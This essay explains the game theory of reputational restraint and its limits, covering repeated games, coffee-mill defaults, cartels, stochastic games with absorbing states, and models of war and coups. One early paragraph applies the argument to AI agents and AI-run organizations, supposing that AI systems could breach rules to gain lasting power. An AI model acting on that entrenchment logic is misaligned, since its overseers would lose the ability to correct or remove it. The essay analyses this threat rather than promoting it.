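# When a single breach buys lasting power: the limits of reputation as a restraint

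## When does the fear of losing future business stop someone from cheating now?

Reputational restraint is when a person or organization behaves well for fear of losing future cooperation, without needing an outside enforcer. A fishmonger who supplies the same restaurant every morning could make extra profit by slipping in yesterday's catch at today's price. But if the restaurant noticed, it would buy elsewhere, and the fishmonger would lose far more from a year of missed orders than one crate of old fish brings in.

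Slipping in the old fish is a breach, meaning that it breaks an agreement, rule or expectation that others rely on. Game theorists, who study choices in which each person's result depends on what others do, call this defection. Their standard model of long-term relationships is the repeated game. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) lists some of the subjects it is used to study: collusion among firms, the conduct of politicians, informal insurance in developing countries, and trade on platforms such as eBay.

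Fear of losing future business stops people from cheating only while that business is worth more than they could gain from a single breach. Some breaches can also prevent later punishment. After a president cancels the next election, or a company wins control over its regulator, the people who would have punished the breach may no longer be able to. The same problem could arise with AI. Companies already deploy AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals over time with "only limited or intermittent human oversight" (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or armed force in which AI systems make most operating decisions, whoever formally owns or heads it. Its AI systems would choose what to work on and approve steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which describes these two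 powers in AI research, calls them direction-setting and authorization.

### A real case: coffee mills

Coffee mills face the same choice as the fishmonger, but with much larger sums at stake. Before the harvest, a mill signs a contract to deliver coffee to a foreign buyer some months later, and a lender advances the mill money based on that contract. The mill buys coffee cherries from farmers, processes them and ships the coffee, and the buyer then repays the lender. The contracts are formal, but courts and arbitrators typically do not enforce them when a mill defaults. If the world price has jumped since signing, a mill that agreed to a fixed price can earn more by selling the promised coffee to someone else.

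Blouin and Macchiavello, in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* (2019), examined 967 such loans to 272 mills in 24 countries. An unexpected 10% rise in the world price raised defaults by almost 3 percentage points on fixed-price contracts, but had no such effect on contracts whose price followed the market. A price rise also makes coffee more expensive to buy from farmers, so the mills may have been unable to afford to deliver. To rule that out, the economists compared deliveries due just before and just after a sudden price rise, at a time of year when the mills had already paid the farmers. The default rate on fixed-price contracts was about 12 percentage points higher for deliveries due in the week after the rise. They conclude that between 42% and 59% of the defaults on these contracts were strategic, meaning that the mill could have delivered and chose not to.

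On Blouin and Macchiavello's main measure, fewer than one scheduled delivery in ten ended in default. They estimate that for the median contract, the mill valued keeping the goodwill of its buyer and lender at 44% of the contract's value. If prices jump and the mill would gain less than that by defaulting, it does better to deliver.

### The condition for cooperation

The repeated prisoner's dilemma models this kind of choice with four payoffs. In each period, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or breach. If both cooperate, each receives C. If both breach, each receives P, for punishment. If only one breaches, that player receives T, for temptation, and the victim receives the lowest payoff. Suppose C = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and the victim receives 0. In a single round, a player does better by breaching whatever the other does, receiving 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates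 and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaches. But if both players breach for this reason, each receives 1, when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

Repetition can change the result, because a breach today can affect what the other player does tomorrow. The discount factor, written δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period's payoff counts relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 now if it comes next period, and 8.1 if it comes the period after that. A δ below 1 can reflect impatience or the chance that the relationship will end. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation among AI models, uses δ in the second sense, as the probability that another round follows.

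A payoff of C in every period is worth C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ). The part of such a sum from the next period on is the continuation value, which is what the player still stands to get from the relationship. Punishment lowers the offender's continuation value. The simplest severe punishment is never to cooperate again after a single breach, a strategy that Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, and many others call the grim trigger.

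Against a player who follows it, the two options compare as follows:

- Cooperating forever is worth C/(1 − δ).
- Breaching now brings T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays as long as the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives the standard condition:

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P)

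With the numbers above, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| δ | Worth of cooperating forever | Worth of breaching now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | Breach |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | Equal |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | Cooperate |

The player weighs a one-time gain of T − C = 2 from cheating against a loss of C − P = 2 in every later period. At δ = 0.9, those losses have a present value of 18.

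A shorter punishment deters less. Slantchev analyzes players who return to cooperation after a fixed number of rounds of punishment, using payoffs that lead to the same thresholds as these. One round never deters a breach, however patient the players are, because the offender gains 2 today and loses 2 tomorrow, when it counts for less. Two rounds are enough once δ reaches about 0.62. As the punishment lengthens, the δ required falls toward 0.5.

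Wolitzky adds that, besides being patient, players must have enough information about each other's actions and make credible threats, meaning threats they would want to carry out when the time came. Even then, they may not cooperate. The folk theorems, which Benoît and Krishna (1996) bring together, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually acceptable outcome, including endless mutual breach.

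Laboratory games support this. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. By the seventh repeated game, when subjects had some experience, 49% of them opened by cooperating where the condition held, against 14% where it did not. The condition therefore matters a good deal, but about half the subjects breached at once even where cooperation could have been worthwhile. Doubt about the other player is part of the reason. With the payoffs used here, someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always breach needs a δ of at least 0.6 before cooperating is worth the risk.

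### How severe a punishment can be

Harsher threats can restrain less patient players, but only up to a limit, which the economist Dilip Abreu worked out. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) reproduces a passage in which he argues that the limits of collusion depend above all on how severe a punishment the firms can credibly threaten. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) proves that each player has a worst credible punishment, and that the others can threaten it for every offence, with no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". This simplifies the theory greatly, but it also means that a very large breach brings no worse punishment than a small one.

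A well-designed punishment can still sustain cooperation at a much lower δ. *Implicit Cartels*, from MIT OpenCourseWare, models two firms with no production costs that hold back output to share a monopoly's profits. If they respond to a breach by competing normally forever, the cartel holds only when δ is about 0.53 or more. A δ of 0.125 is enough under a "carrot and stick" scheme, in which both firms respond to a breach by flooding the market for one period, driving the price to zero, and then return to the cartel. A firm that refuses to join in sets off another round of flooding. But no scheme can push the value of a firm's future below zero, because a firm can always stop producing.

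In the prisoner's dilemma, no other threat can bring the requirement below 0.5. A player who always breaches gets at least 1 per period, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this floor the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. The grim trigger already holds the offender to exactly that amount, so no threat can punish the offender more harshly.

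How low the floor is in practice depends partly on who learns of the breach. Tewolde and colleagues distinguish repetition, where the same players meet again, from reputation, where each player meets new partners who can see its past dealings. In *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), a survey of models with many partners, Wolitzky also stresses what people know and which punishments are feasible. The floor was fairly high for the coffee mills. Those that defaulted were less likely to get another loan from the same lender, but Blouin and Macchiavello tracked them down and found nearly all of them still operating years later.

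### When the prize is unusually large

The gain from cheating can change from day to day while the worst possible punishment stays the same. With C = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, permanent punishment lowers the offender's future payoffs by 18 in present value, so cooperation holds for any temptation T up to 21. If an unexpected chance worth 22 comes along, the same player does better to take it, despite being just as patient as before and having just as much to lose.

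Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, built a theory of cartels on this problem. A few firms keep prices high without a written agreement because each expects that undercutting the others would permanently bring on competitive pricing. A firm that undercuts during a boom, when demand is high, captures an unusually large market, but its punishment is no larger than usual because it depends on average demand in later years. The temptation to undercut is therefore often greatest in booms, so the firms settle for lower prices then to make undercutting less profitable.

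The economists set out their evidence in an earlier version of their paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984). From 1880 to 1886, the railroad cartel on the Chicago–New York route had its worst price wars in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years with the largest rail shipments of wheat. American carmakers appear to have priced competitively in 1955, when production rose 45%, and collusively in the slower years just before and after. The real price of cement rose in the recession years 1954 and 1958 and fell in 1955 and 1959.

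Other evidence is less favorable. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions. Prices in high-margin industries did, however, move against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts. The coffee study is stronger evidence for the general point, because Blouin and Macchiavello could measure how far the price had moved on each contract and compare it with what the mill did.

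People who trade without reliable enforcement can limit how much a partner would gain by cheating. Brugués (2026), in *Take the Goods and Run*, studied sales on credit among manufacturers in Ecuador, where a buyer can take delivery and then not pay. Trade between a seller and a buyer starts out inefficiently low, which limits what a new buyer can gain by not paying, and approaches the efficient level as the relationship ages.

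### What the ordinary theory takes for granted

In the baseline model that Wolitzky describes, a fixed set of players plays the same game in every period, and the past matters only because players remember it and respond to it. For the fishmonger's customers, relying on this model involves three assumptions:

- The same game goes on after a breach. The fishmonger wakes up the next day in the same market, with the same need for customers. A breach that brings entrenchment, a lasting position in which others can no longer punish or remove the offender, changes the game.
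- The punishers keep their power. The restaurant can still buy from someone else, which would not be true if the fishmonger had used the extra profit to buy up every other stall.
- The offender really bears the penalty. Lost orders reduce the fishmonger's income automatically, whereas a fine achieves little against someone who cannot pay it or is out of reach.

When these assumptions fail, reputation fails to deter a breach for a different reason than it does under a short horizon, where the offender has no future business to lose. Slantchev explains the short-horizon case by working backward. If both players know which round is the last, nobody can punish a breach in that round, so both breach. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they breach there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People seldom reason all the way back, but Dal Bó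 and Fréchette note that cooperation in the laboratory tends to collapse as a known end approaches.

A trader about to retire has a δ close to zero. Someone who breaches to gain lasting power may have a δ close to 1, because they have a long future, care about it a great deal, and expect to control it.

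## What changes when one breach alters the game for good?

In the standard condition, a breach brings one period of extra profit and then a loss in every later period. A general who attempts a coup goes to prison if it fails, but if it succeeds, the judges who would have passed sentence now take the general's orders. The standard condition has no term for this second outcome.

Suppose a breach leads to entrenchment with probability q. The offender then receives E, which is larger than C, in every later period. With probability 1 − q the attempt fails, and the offender receives P in every later period, as before. The condition that follows is an illustration with invented payoffs. It combines two standard parts, the grim trigger and an expected value.

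### The entrenchment condition

Cooperating forever is still worth C/(1 − δ). Breaching brings T now and an expected qE + (1 − q)P in each later period, which is worth T + δ[qE + (1 − q)P]/(1 − δ). By the same steps as before, cooperation holds only if:

C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[qE + (1 − q)P]

If q is zero, this is the ordinary condition again. Solving for q gives q*, the highest chance of entrenchment at which cooperating still pays:

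q* = [C − (1 − δ)T − δP] / [δ(E − P)]

With the payoffs used earlier (C = 3, T = 5 and P = 1) and E = 10, q* is zero at δ = 0.5. Cooperation is only just worthwhile there without entrenchment, so any chance of entrenchment makes a breach worth more. At δ = 0.9, q* is about 0.20. Cooperating is then worth 30, while a breach is worth 22.1 with a 10% chance of entrenchment and 34.3 with a 25% chance.

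Making the player still more patient hardly helps. As δ approaches 1, the current period counts for less and less, and T drops out of the comparison. The player is left choosing between C for certain and a lottery between E and P, so q* can never rise above

(C − P)/(E − P) = 2/9, or about 22%.

With a larger prize, this ceiling is much lower:

| δ | q* if E = 10 | q* if E = 100 | q* if E = 1,000 |
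|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 7.4% | 0.67% | 0.07% |
| 0.9 | 19.8% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 0.99 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| Ceiling | 22.2% | 2.0% | 0.20% |

Patience cannot make up for a large enough prize, because a patient player gives more weight to a lasting reward as well as to a lasting punishment. The highest chance of a successful breach at which a player still cooperates is roughly inversely proportional to the prize, so a prize ten times as large cuts it to about a tenth. With E = 1,000, even an extremely patient player cooperates only if a breach is at least 99.8% likely to fail.

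The ceiling rises if cooperation becomes more valuable, punishment harsher, or entrenchment less attractive. If E were no larger than C, the ceiling would be 100% or more, and a patient enough player would cooperate even if a breach were certain to succeed.

### Games that change as people play them

An ordinary repeated game cannot represent a coup, because the players face the same choices and payoffs in every period. Lloyd Shapley removed that restriction in 1953 with stochastic games, which Solan and Vieille call the first general dynamic model of a game in *Stochastic games* (2015). In the model, as Solan describes it in *Acceptable Strategy Profiles in Stochastic Games* (2018), the game is in some state each period, which the players can see. Their actions and the current state together determine each player's payoff and the probability of each possible state in the next period. A state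 might describe how many fish remain in a lake or which firm owns the better technology. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

A state is absorbing if the game, once in it, stays there with probability 1 whatever the players do. Permanent entrenchment is an absorbing state, so the other players cannot undo it. The punishment that follows a failed breach also lasts forever in the example, but it is not absorbing. It lasts only because the other players keep it up, and they could forgive the offender at any time.

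An absorbing state, which a game never leaves once it enters, can undo what repetition achieves. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, point out that any one-off game can be written as the first period of a stochastic game with two states, one of them absorbing. If the game moves to the absorbing state after one round whatever the players do, they are in the same position as strangers who meet once. Fudenberg and Yamamoto add that irreversibility allows the kind of backward reasoning that unravels cooperation when everyone knows which round is the last. A successful coup has a similar effect, except that the offender chooses when the last round happens.

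### What the folk theorems for these games assume

Folk theorems do exist for stochastic games. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved one that covers a wide range of economic models, and concluded that stochastic and ordinary repeated games have an "underlying unity" when players are very patient. Dutta assumed that players observe each other's actions. Two papers published in 2011 extended the result to players who see only a public and possibly misleading signal of each other's actions, such as a market price. These were the final version of Fudenberg and Yamamoto's paper and a paper first circulated as *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009).

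All three results require that the game's starting state hardly matter in the long run. Dutta assumes that the payoffs players can reach, and each player's minmax payoff, become the same from every starting state. Hörner and colleagues assume this of the payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto assume irreducibility, which is easier to check against a real case. For any player and any two states, the other players must be able to move the game from one state to the other with positive probability, perhaps through several states in between, whatever that player does. Their example is an industry where a firm gains know-how by making sales and loses it through "organizational forgetting", so a firm that pulls ahead cannot be sure of keeping its lead.

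The proof follows the players from one state until the game next returns to that state. Rewards and punishments for what they did in between begin only then. Very patient players do not mind the wait, but if an offender can prevent the return, the punishment never begins.

Suppose one state of the game is a country with free elections and another is a dictatorship whose ruler controls the army and counts the votes. Irreducibility requires that the citizens have some course of action that could restore free elections, whatever the ruler does. They have no such course against an entrenched ruler, so the assumption excludes irreversible seizures of power. It also excludes a dictatorship that can end only if the ruler chooses to step down, even though that dictatorship is not an absorbing state.

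The folk theorems apply to games in which nobody can seize power for good, so they do not show that patient players will refrain from seizing it when they can.

### Patience without the assumption

Renault and Ziliotto (2018), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, dropped the assumption because many real actions, such as investing or using up a natural resource, have irreversible effects. They asked whether the set of payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium converges as δ approaches 1. It does if players use only strategies that depend on the current state, and so respond to past breaches only through their effect on that state, but it may not if players can use any strategy.

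In the simplest example, the first player can stop the game at once and receive 1/2 in every period, leaving the second player with nothing. If the first player continues, the second can stop on the same terms. If both continue, the first player receives 1 in every period and the second receives nothing, until they switch together to a permanent ("absorbing") state in which these payoffs are reversed. If they fail to coordinate the switch, both lose 1 in every period from then on.

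Each player could have had 1/2 by stopping, so neither will continue for less. Since the total is only 1, each must receive exactly 1/2 in present value. That happens only if the switch comes after a whole number of periods N for which δ to the power N equals 1/2. This works at δ ≈ 0.933, where N is 10, and at δ ≈ 0.939, where N is 11. At δ = 0.935 no whole number works, so the first player stops immediately and the second gets nothing. These gaps recur all the way up to 1, so small increases in patience can make cooperation impossible, then possible, then impossible again.

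Renault and Ziliotto acknowledge that this example is fragile, because the difficulty would disappear if the players could toss a coin in public to decide who gets everything. They also built an example that public randomization does not fix, in which the players receive only signals about the current state. With one choice of parameters, every equilibrium gives each player between 0.25 and 0.35 for some values of δ and between 0.65 and 0.75 for others. Both groups include values arbitrarily close to 1, so an observer who knew only that the players were extremely patient could not tell whether they would do well or badly.

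Renault and Ziliotto constructed these games to disprove a general claim, so the games are not evidence of how often cooperation fails in practice. They do rule out a folk theorem that covers every stochastic game.

A more limited theorem is possible. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, allow absorbing states, and mention a firm whose technological breakthrough might permanently capture a market. They let players act more often rather than making them more patient, and hold fixed the yearly discount rate and the yearly rate at which states change. Firms might adjust prices every day, while breakthroughs remain rare. The players can then police each other's daily conduct closely, but what they can sustain depends on the state they start in. Each action counts both for its immediate payoff and for the chance that it changes the state,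 so a small chance of a very large lasting gain can still outweigh everything else.

### If entrenchment does not last

Few positions of power are truly permanent, and the chance of losing one reduces what it is worth. Let each period be a year, and suppose that an entrenched offender has a chance h of losing power each year and receives P in every year after that. The position is then worth as much as a constant yearly payoff of

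P + (E − P) × (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δh).

With E = 10, this gives:

| Yearly chance of losing power | Equivalent E at δ = 0.9 | q* at δ = 0.9 | Equivalent E at δ = 0.99 | q* at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 19.8% | 10 | 22.0% |
| 1% | 9.3 | 21.5% | 5.5 | 43.8% |
| 5% | 7.2 | 28.6% | 2.5 | No limit |
| 10% | 5.7 | 37.5% | 1.8 | No limit |

"No limit" means that the player does better by cooperating even if a breach is certain to succeed. At δ = 0.99, this is true if the offender has a 5% chance of losing power each year. The offender would hold power for about 20 years on average, but a very patient player also gives great weight to the long punishment afterward.

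As in the folk theorem, sufficient patience restores cooperation if the others can always bring the old game back with some probability. But the patience required can be far more than anyone has. If the old game has a 0.1% chance of returning each year and E = 10, a player who was sure of success would cooperate only with a δ of about 0.9997 or more. At that δ, a payoff a thousand years away is worth about three quarters of the same payoff today. A larger prize also weakens the effect. With E = 1,000, δ = 0.99 and a 5% yearly chance of losing power, q* is still only about 1.2%.

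Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, found the same effect in a model of war. In each period, two countries choose how heavily to arm, then either divide a resource worth R or fight over it. In some periods, the winner of a fight can pay to eliminate the loser and take the whole resource from then on. If elimination is permanent, the winner's future gain is worth δR/(1 − δ). If the loser has a chance γ of recovering in each period, the gain is worth δR/(1 − δ + δγ). A 5% chance of recovery cuts the gain from 9R to about 6.2R at δ = 0.9, and from 99R to about 16.6R at δ = 0.99.

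When elimination is permanent and δ approaches 1, the countries in this model can cooperate only until one of them might eliminate the other, and then they fight. When the loser can recover, lasting cooperation becomes possible, though the countries may also cycle between peace and war. Caro-Burnett and colleagues give several historical cases of temporary elimination. Napoleon went into exile on Elba in 1814 and soon returned to power. Iraq spent a decade rebuilding the forces it had lost in the 1991 Gulf War.

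The calculation treats h as fixed, but an entrenched offender can work to reduce it, for example by buying the army's loyalty or jailing likely successors. If h falls from 5% to 1% at δ = 0.99, the equivalent value of E rises from 2.5 to 5.5. A low starting value for E may therefore be misleading if the offender can use power to secure more power. But entrenchment is worth less once we count the money and effort needed to hold on to power, and the risk that a ruler who loses it will end up much worse off than someone whose first attempt failed.

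### Misjudging the prize

E may also be smaller than it looks because some gains exist only while others cooperate. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) models firms that can either share a market or try to bankrupt each other. If two firms sell identical goods, a lone survivor earns twice what each earned by sharing. But if the firms are shops at opposite ends of a street, each mainly attracts the customers who live nearby. In Wiseman's example, each shop already earns as much by sharing the market as it would alone, so E equals C and there is nothing to gain from a price war.

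E also measures how much the offender values the prize, which need not grow in proportion to the prize's size. A player with bounded desires might value control of a continent little more than control of a city.

These corrections restrain only an offender who makes them, because the choice to breach depends on what the offender believes about E and q. Suppose entrenchment is worth 10 but a general thinks it is worth 100. At δ = 0.9, the general will attempt a coup with a 5% chance of success. Cooperating would be worth considerably more to the general on average, but that does not protect the coup's victims.

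The basic condition understates the danger in one respect, because it allows the offender only one attempt. Suppose instead that an offender under punishment gets a new chance q of entrenchment in every period. The value of being under punishment, V, then satisfies V = P + δ[qE/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)V], and a first breach is worth V + T − P. With E = 10 and δ = 0.9, q* falls from 19.8% to 2.4%. Whether failed offenders keep the means to try again may therefore matter as much as their chance of succeeding the first time.

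### When the others can strike first

So far we have assumed that the other players wait. In reality, they may see an attempt coming and stop it, which lowers q. But a rival who can strike first is also a danger to a player who would otherwise cooperate.

Suppose each period of cooperation carries a 5% chance that a rival will seize power and leave the player with 0 forever, and that breaching first removes this danger. At δ = 0.9, the average value of cooperating falls from 3 to about 2.1 per period, and q* falls from 19.8% to 8.3%. If the chance is 10%, q* is only 2.2%. Above about 13%, the player does better to breach even with no chance of entrenchment, because breaching protects it from the rival. Each player's readiness to breach also gives the other more reason to breach first.

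Wiseman's firms are in this position. Their financial strength rises and falls at random, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive a price war. A firm that is ahead today knows that its rival may soon be ahead, so it attacks while it has the advantage. The weaker firm would promise a large share of its future profits to be left alone, but its rival knows that it would no longer want to pay once it became the stronger firm.

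Wiseman proves that a price war breaks out almost at once, and continues until at most one firm is left, if the firms are patient, no new competitors can enter, and the best-placed firm's chance of winning is higher than an equal share of the cartel's profits divided by a monopolist's profit. This threshold closely resembles the ceiling on q*. A bankrupt firm earns nothing, so P is zero and the ceiling becomes C/E. For two firms selling identical goods, the threshold is 50%, which a clearly stronger firm can easily exceed.

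Defending against a first strike also makes peace less valuable. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can limit their military competition only as far as a "war constraint" allows. Weapons bought to deter an attack reduce the value of the status quo, which makes attacking more tempting and so requires more weapons. In the example used here, if defense lowers each player's payoff by 1 per period, C falls from 3 to 2 and the ceiling on q* falls from 2/9 to 1/9. Defense is then worthwhile only if it reduces the attacker's chance of success by more than 1/9.

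Removing the chance of a final victory can work better. Wiseman found that firms may be able to sustain a cartel after all if newcomers can enter the market at a small cost. A newcomer might risk a price war against a single survivor, but its chances against several established firms are much worse. Each member therefore has a reason to keep the others in business.

The American railroad cartel of the 1880s, whose price wars Rotemberg and Saloner studied, had a different safeguard. Courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to attract business. A railroad that drove a competitor into bankruptcy could still have to compete with it afterward, and the competitor's costs would be lower.

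## Can caring more about the future make a breach more attractive?

In the examples of entrenchment so far, T = 5 and C = 3, so a breach brings an immediate gain, whatever happens later. Wars and coups rarely do. A general who plans a coup has to buy off other officers, risk arrest and perhaps fight for the capital before he gains anything. When a breach brings losses first and gains later, patience encourages it instead of deterring it. A player who cares more about the future is more tempted, because the losses are soon over and the gains last.

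### A costly coup

Suppose T = −5 and the coup has a 40% chance of success, with C = 3, P = 1 and E = 10 as before. At δ = 0.7, staying loyal is worth 10 and the coup about 5.7, so the general stays loyal. At δ = 0.9, loyalty is worth 30 and the coup about 36.4, so greater patience alone makes the general prefer the coup.

The highest chance of success at which cooperating still pays, q*, therefore falls as δ rises:

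| δ | q* if T = 5 | q* if T = 3 | q* if T = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 22.2% | No limit |
| 0.7 | 12.7% | 22.2% | 60.3% |
| 0.9 | 19.8% | 22.2% | 32.1% |
| 0.99 | 22.0% | 22.2% | 23.1% |

If L stands for qE + (1 − q)P, the expected payoff in each period after the breach, the entrenchment condition becomes C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δL. Greater patience therefore moves weight from T to L. This protects cooperation when T > C > L, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but undermines it when T < C < L. In the general's coup, a 40% chance of success makes L equal to 4.6, so patience undermines cooperation.

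At any given δ, a coup with an initial loss is less tempting than a breach that brings an immediate gain. But this difference shrinks as plotters become more patient, and all three columns approach the same ceiling of 22.2%. Increasing the initial loss therefore deters impatient plotters much more than patient ones. If the loss were ten times as large (T = −50), q* would rise from 32% to 88% at δ = 0.9, but only from 23% to 28% at δ = 0.99. Lowering the chance of success or the value of the prize works better against a very patient plotter.

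### Fighting as an investment

Game theorists call the weight of future dealings on present choices the "shadow of the future", and usually expect a longer shadow to help cooperation. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that it can do the opposite. In their model of conflict over time, four things make the outcome more wasteful:

- the parties value the future more;
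- their resources can grow faster;
- they start with more resources;
- conflict is more effective.

Faster growth resembles greater patience because it makes later payoffs larger relative to present ones. In Skaperdas's later work, the effectiveness of conflict is how strongly extra arms raise a side's chance of winning.

Later models made the argument more explicit. In Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas's *Conflict Without Misperception or Incomplete Information* (2000), two sides that know everything relevant may still fight, because winning now improves the victor's position later. This differs from a common explanation of war, that each side misjudges the other's strength or resolve. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) concerns the difficulty Wiseman's weaker firm faced. A side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep sharing the gains.

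*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) gives the clearest version. In each period, two rivals dispute a prize. Each spends money on arms or lawyers to maintain its claim, because they can't make an enforceable agreement to stop. They can settle by dividing the prize according to their strength, or they can fight. Fighting destroys part of the current prize, but the winner gets the whole prize in every later period and has no rival to guard against.

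For the two rivals taken together, a fight has a one-time cost D, the part of the prize that it destroys. It also saves what both would have spent on guarding their claims in every later period. Call that combined spending G. Fighting is the equilibrium outcome if the savings are larger:

δG/(1 − δ) > D

Suppose D = 30 and G = 60. The savings are worth 30 at δ = 1/3, 60 at δ = 0.5 and 540 at δ = 0.9, so the rivals settle only if δ is 1/3 or less. Above that, no payment between them can keep the peace, because peace leaves them less to divide than war does. If there were only one period, they would always settle, because a fight would be destructive and there would be no later periods in which to save.

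This calculation holds spending on arms fixed. When the rivals choose how much to spend, patience makes a breach even more attractive, because patient rivals value a lasting prize more and arm more heavily to win it. If a fight destroys half the current prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles what each side spends. Peace then costs more to maintain, so ending the rivalry saves more.

McBride and Skaperdas show that a company can choose to go to court for the same reason. Suppose it faces a new plaintiff every year, and each would accept a settlement. Settling is cheaper this year, but a victory in court would discourage later plaintiffs. The more the company cares about later years, the wider the range of cases in which it refuses to settle. This can happen even if no single judgment is final, as long as a judgment changes the company's later position and a settlement does not.

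### Paying to remove a rival

Victory removes the rival automatically in McBride and Skaperdas's model, but in the model of war by Caro-Burnett and colleagues, the winner has to spend resources to remove it. Caro-Burnett and colleagues also assume that diplomacy always leads the countries to the best equilibrium available to them, so any war in their model results from the incentives rather than a blunder.

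Suppose the disputed resource is worth 10 per period and war destroys a fifth of the current supply. If neither country can ever eliminate the other, patience supports cooperation as it usually does, and a discount factor δ of 0.5 is enough for both to disarm and share the resource forever.

Now suppose that a winner can pay to eliminate the loser for good. A country that acquires even a few weapons is certain to beat a disarmed neighbor, and can then keep the whole resource. By Caro-Burnett and colleagues' formula, elimination has to cost at least 8 to deter this at δ = 0.5, 48 at δ = 0.9, and 498 at δ = 0.99. If each period is a year, 498 is about fifty years' worth of the entire resource. For any fixed cost, a patient enough country would pay it.

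Countries in the model can also keep the peace by disarming in ordinary periods and arming when a chance to eliminate the other arises, so that neither would be sure of winning. Military spending then rises and falls without a war. But if the arms are expensive enough, both countries can expect to do better by cooperating only until the chance arises and then fighting, so even perfect diplomacy would not prevent that war.

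### What people do in the laboratory

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2008. In each match, two students had 100 points per round to divide, and each chose once between "split" and "flip". If both chose to split, each received 20 points in every round (50 minus a fee of 30). If either chose to flip, the computer tossed a coin. The winner received 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and then received nothing. The chance of another round was 0%, 50% or 75%.

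This closely matches the entrenchment condition, with C = 20, E = 100, P = 0 and a 50% chance of success. T is 5, the average of the winner's and loser's first-round payoffs. Flipping has a higher expected payoff when δ is above 1/3.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping | Choices to flip | Matches in which both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
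| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

A longer future more than doubled the share of choices to flip. Most of the increase came between 0 and 50%, and the small further rise at 75% could easily be due to chance. Of the 72 students, 39 flipped more often in both longer games than in the one-round game.

The experiment shows that people respond to the value of a lasting advantage. It is weaker evidence about reputation, because the students chose only once per match and a peaceful split then applied for the rest of the match. They could not build trust or threaten retaliation.

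Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) reports an experiment in which players bargained repeatedly. The experiment used James Fearon's 1995 model of preventive war, in which one side fights now because it expects to be weaker later. In each period, player A offers player B a share of a prize worth 1. If B rejects the offer, each player pays 0.2 and a lottery decides who keeps the whole prize from then on. B's chance of winning the lottery is 70% in the first period and 30% in every later one.

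At δ = 0.7, fighting in the first period is worth about 2.1 to B. If A gave B the entire prize in that period, B could still expect only 0.24 in each later period, for a total of about 1.6. To avoid a fight, A would have to promise B more in later periods, but B could not rely on that promise. At δ = 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.8, and B should accept any offer of at least 0.73.

Tingley ran the game with 72 students, half at each value of δ. Every student played each of the others in the session, and then they all played a second time. In the first series of games, students rejected 54% of opening offers at δ = 0.7 and 55% at δ = 0.3. In the second, they rejected 63% at δ = 0.7 and 51% at δ = 0.3, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

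Generous offers of 0.7 or more separate the two cases best. In the second series, students rejected 61% of these at δ = 0.7 and 35% at δ = 0.3. Low offers partly explain the high overall rejection rate at δ = 0.3. Offers there averaged 0.56 in the first series and 0.63 in the second, well below the 0.73 that theory predicts.

### Why ordinary experiments find the opposite

In most repeated-game experiments, including those that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, a longer future helps cooperation, though the effect is not always large. Tingley mentions a 1994 experiment by Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal on contributions to a shared good, in which repetition made only a small difference. McBride and Skaperdas chose their three continuation probabilities to match an earlier experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, in which the prospect of further rounds made people more cooperative.

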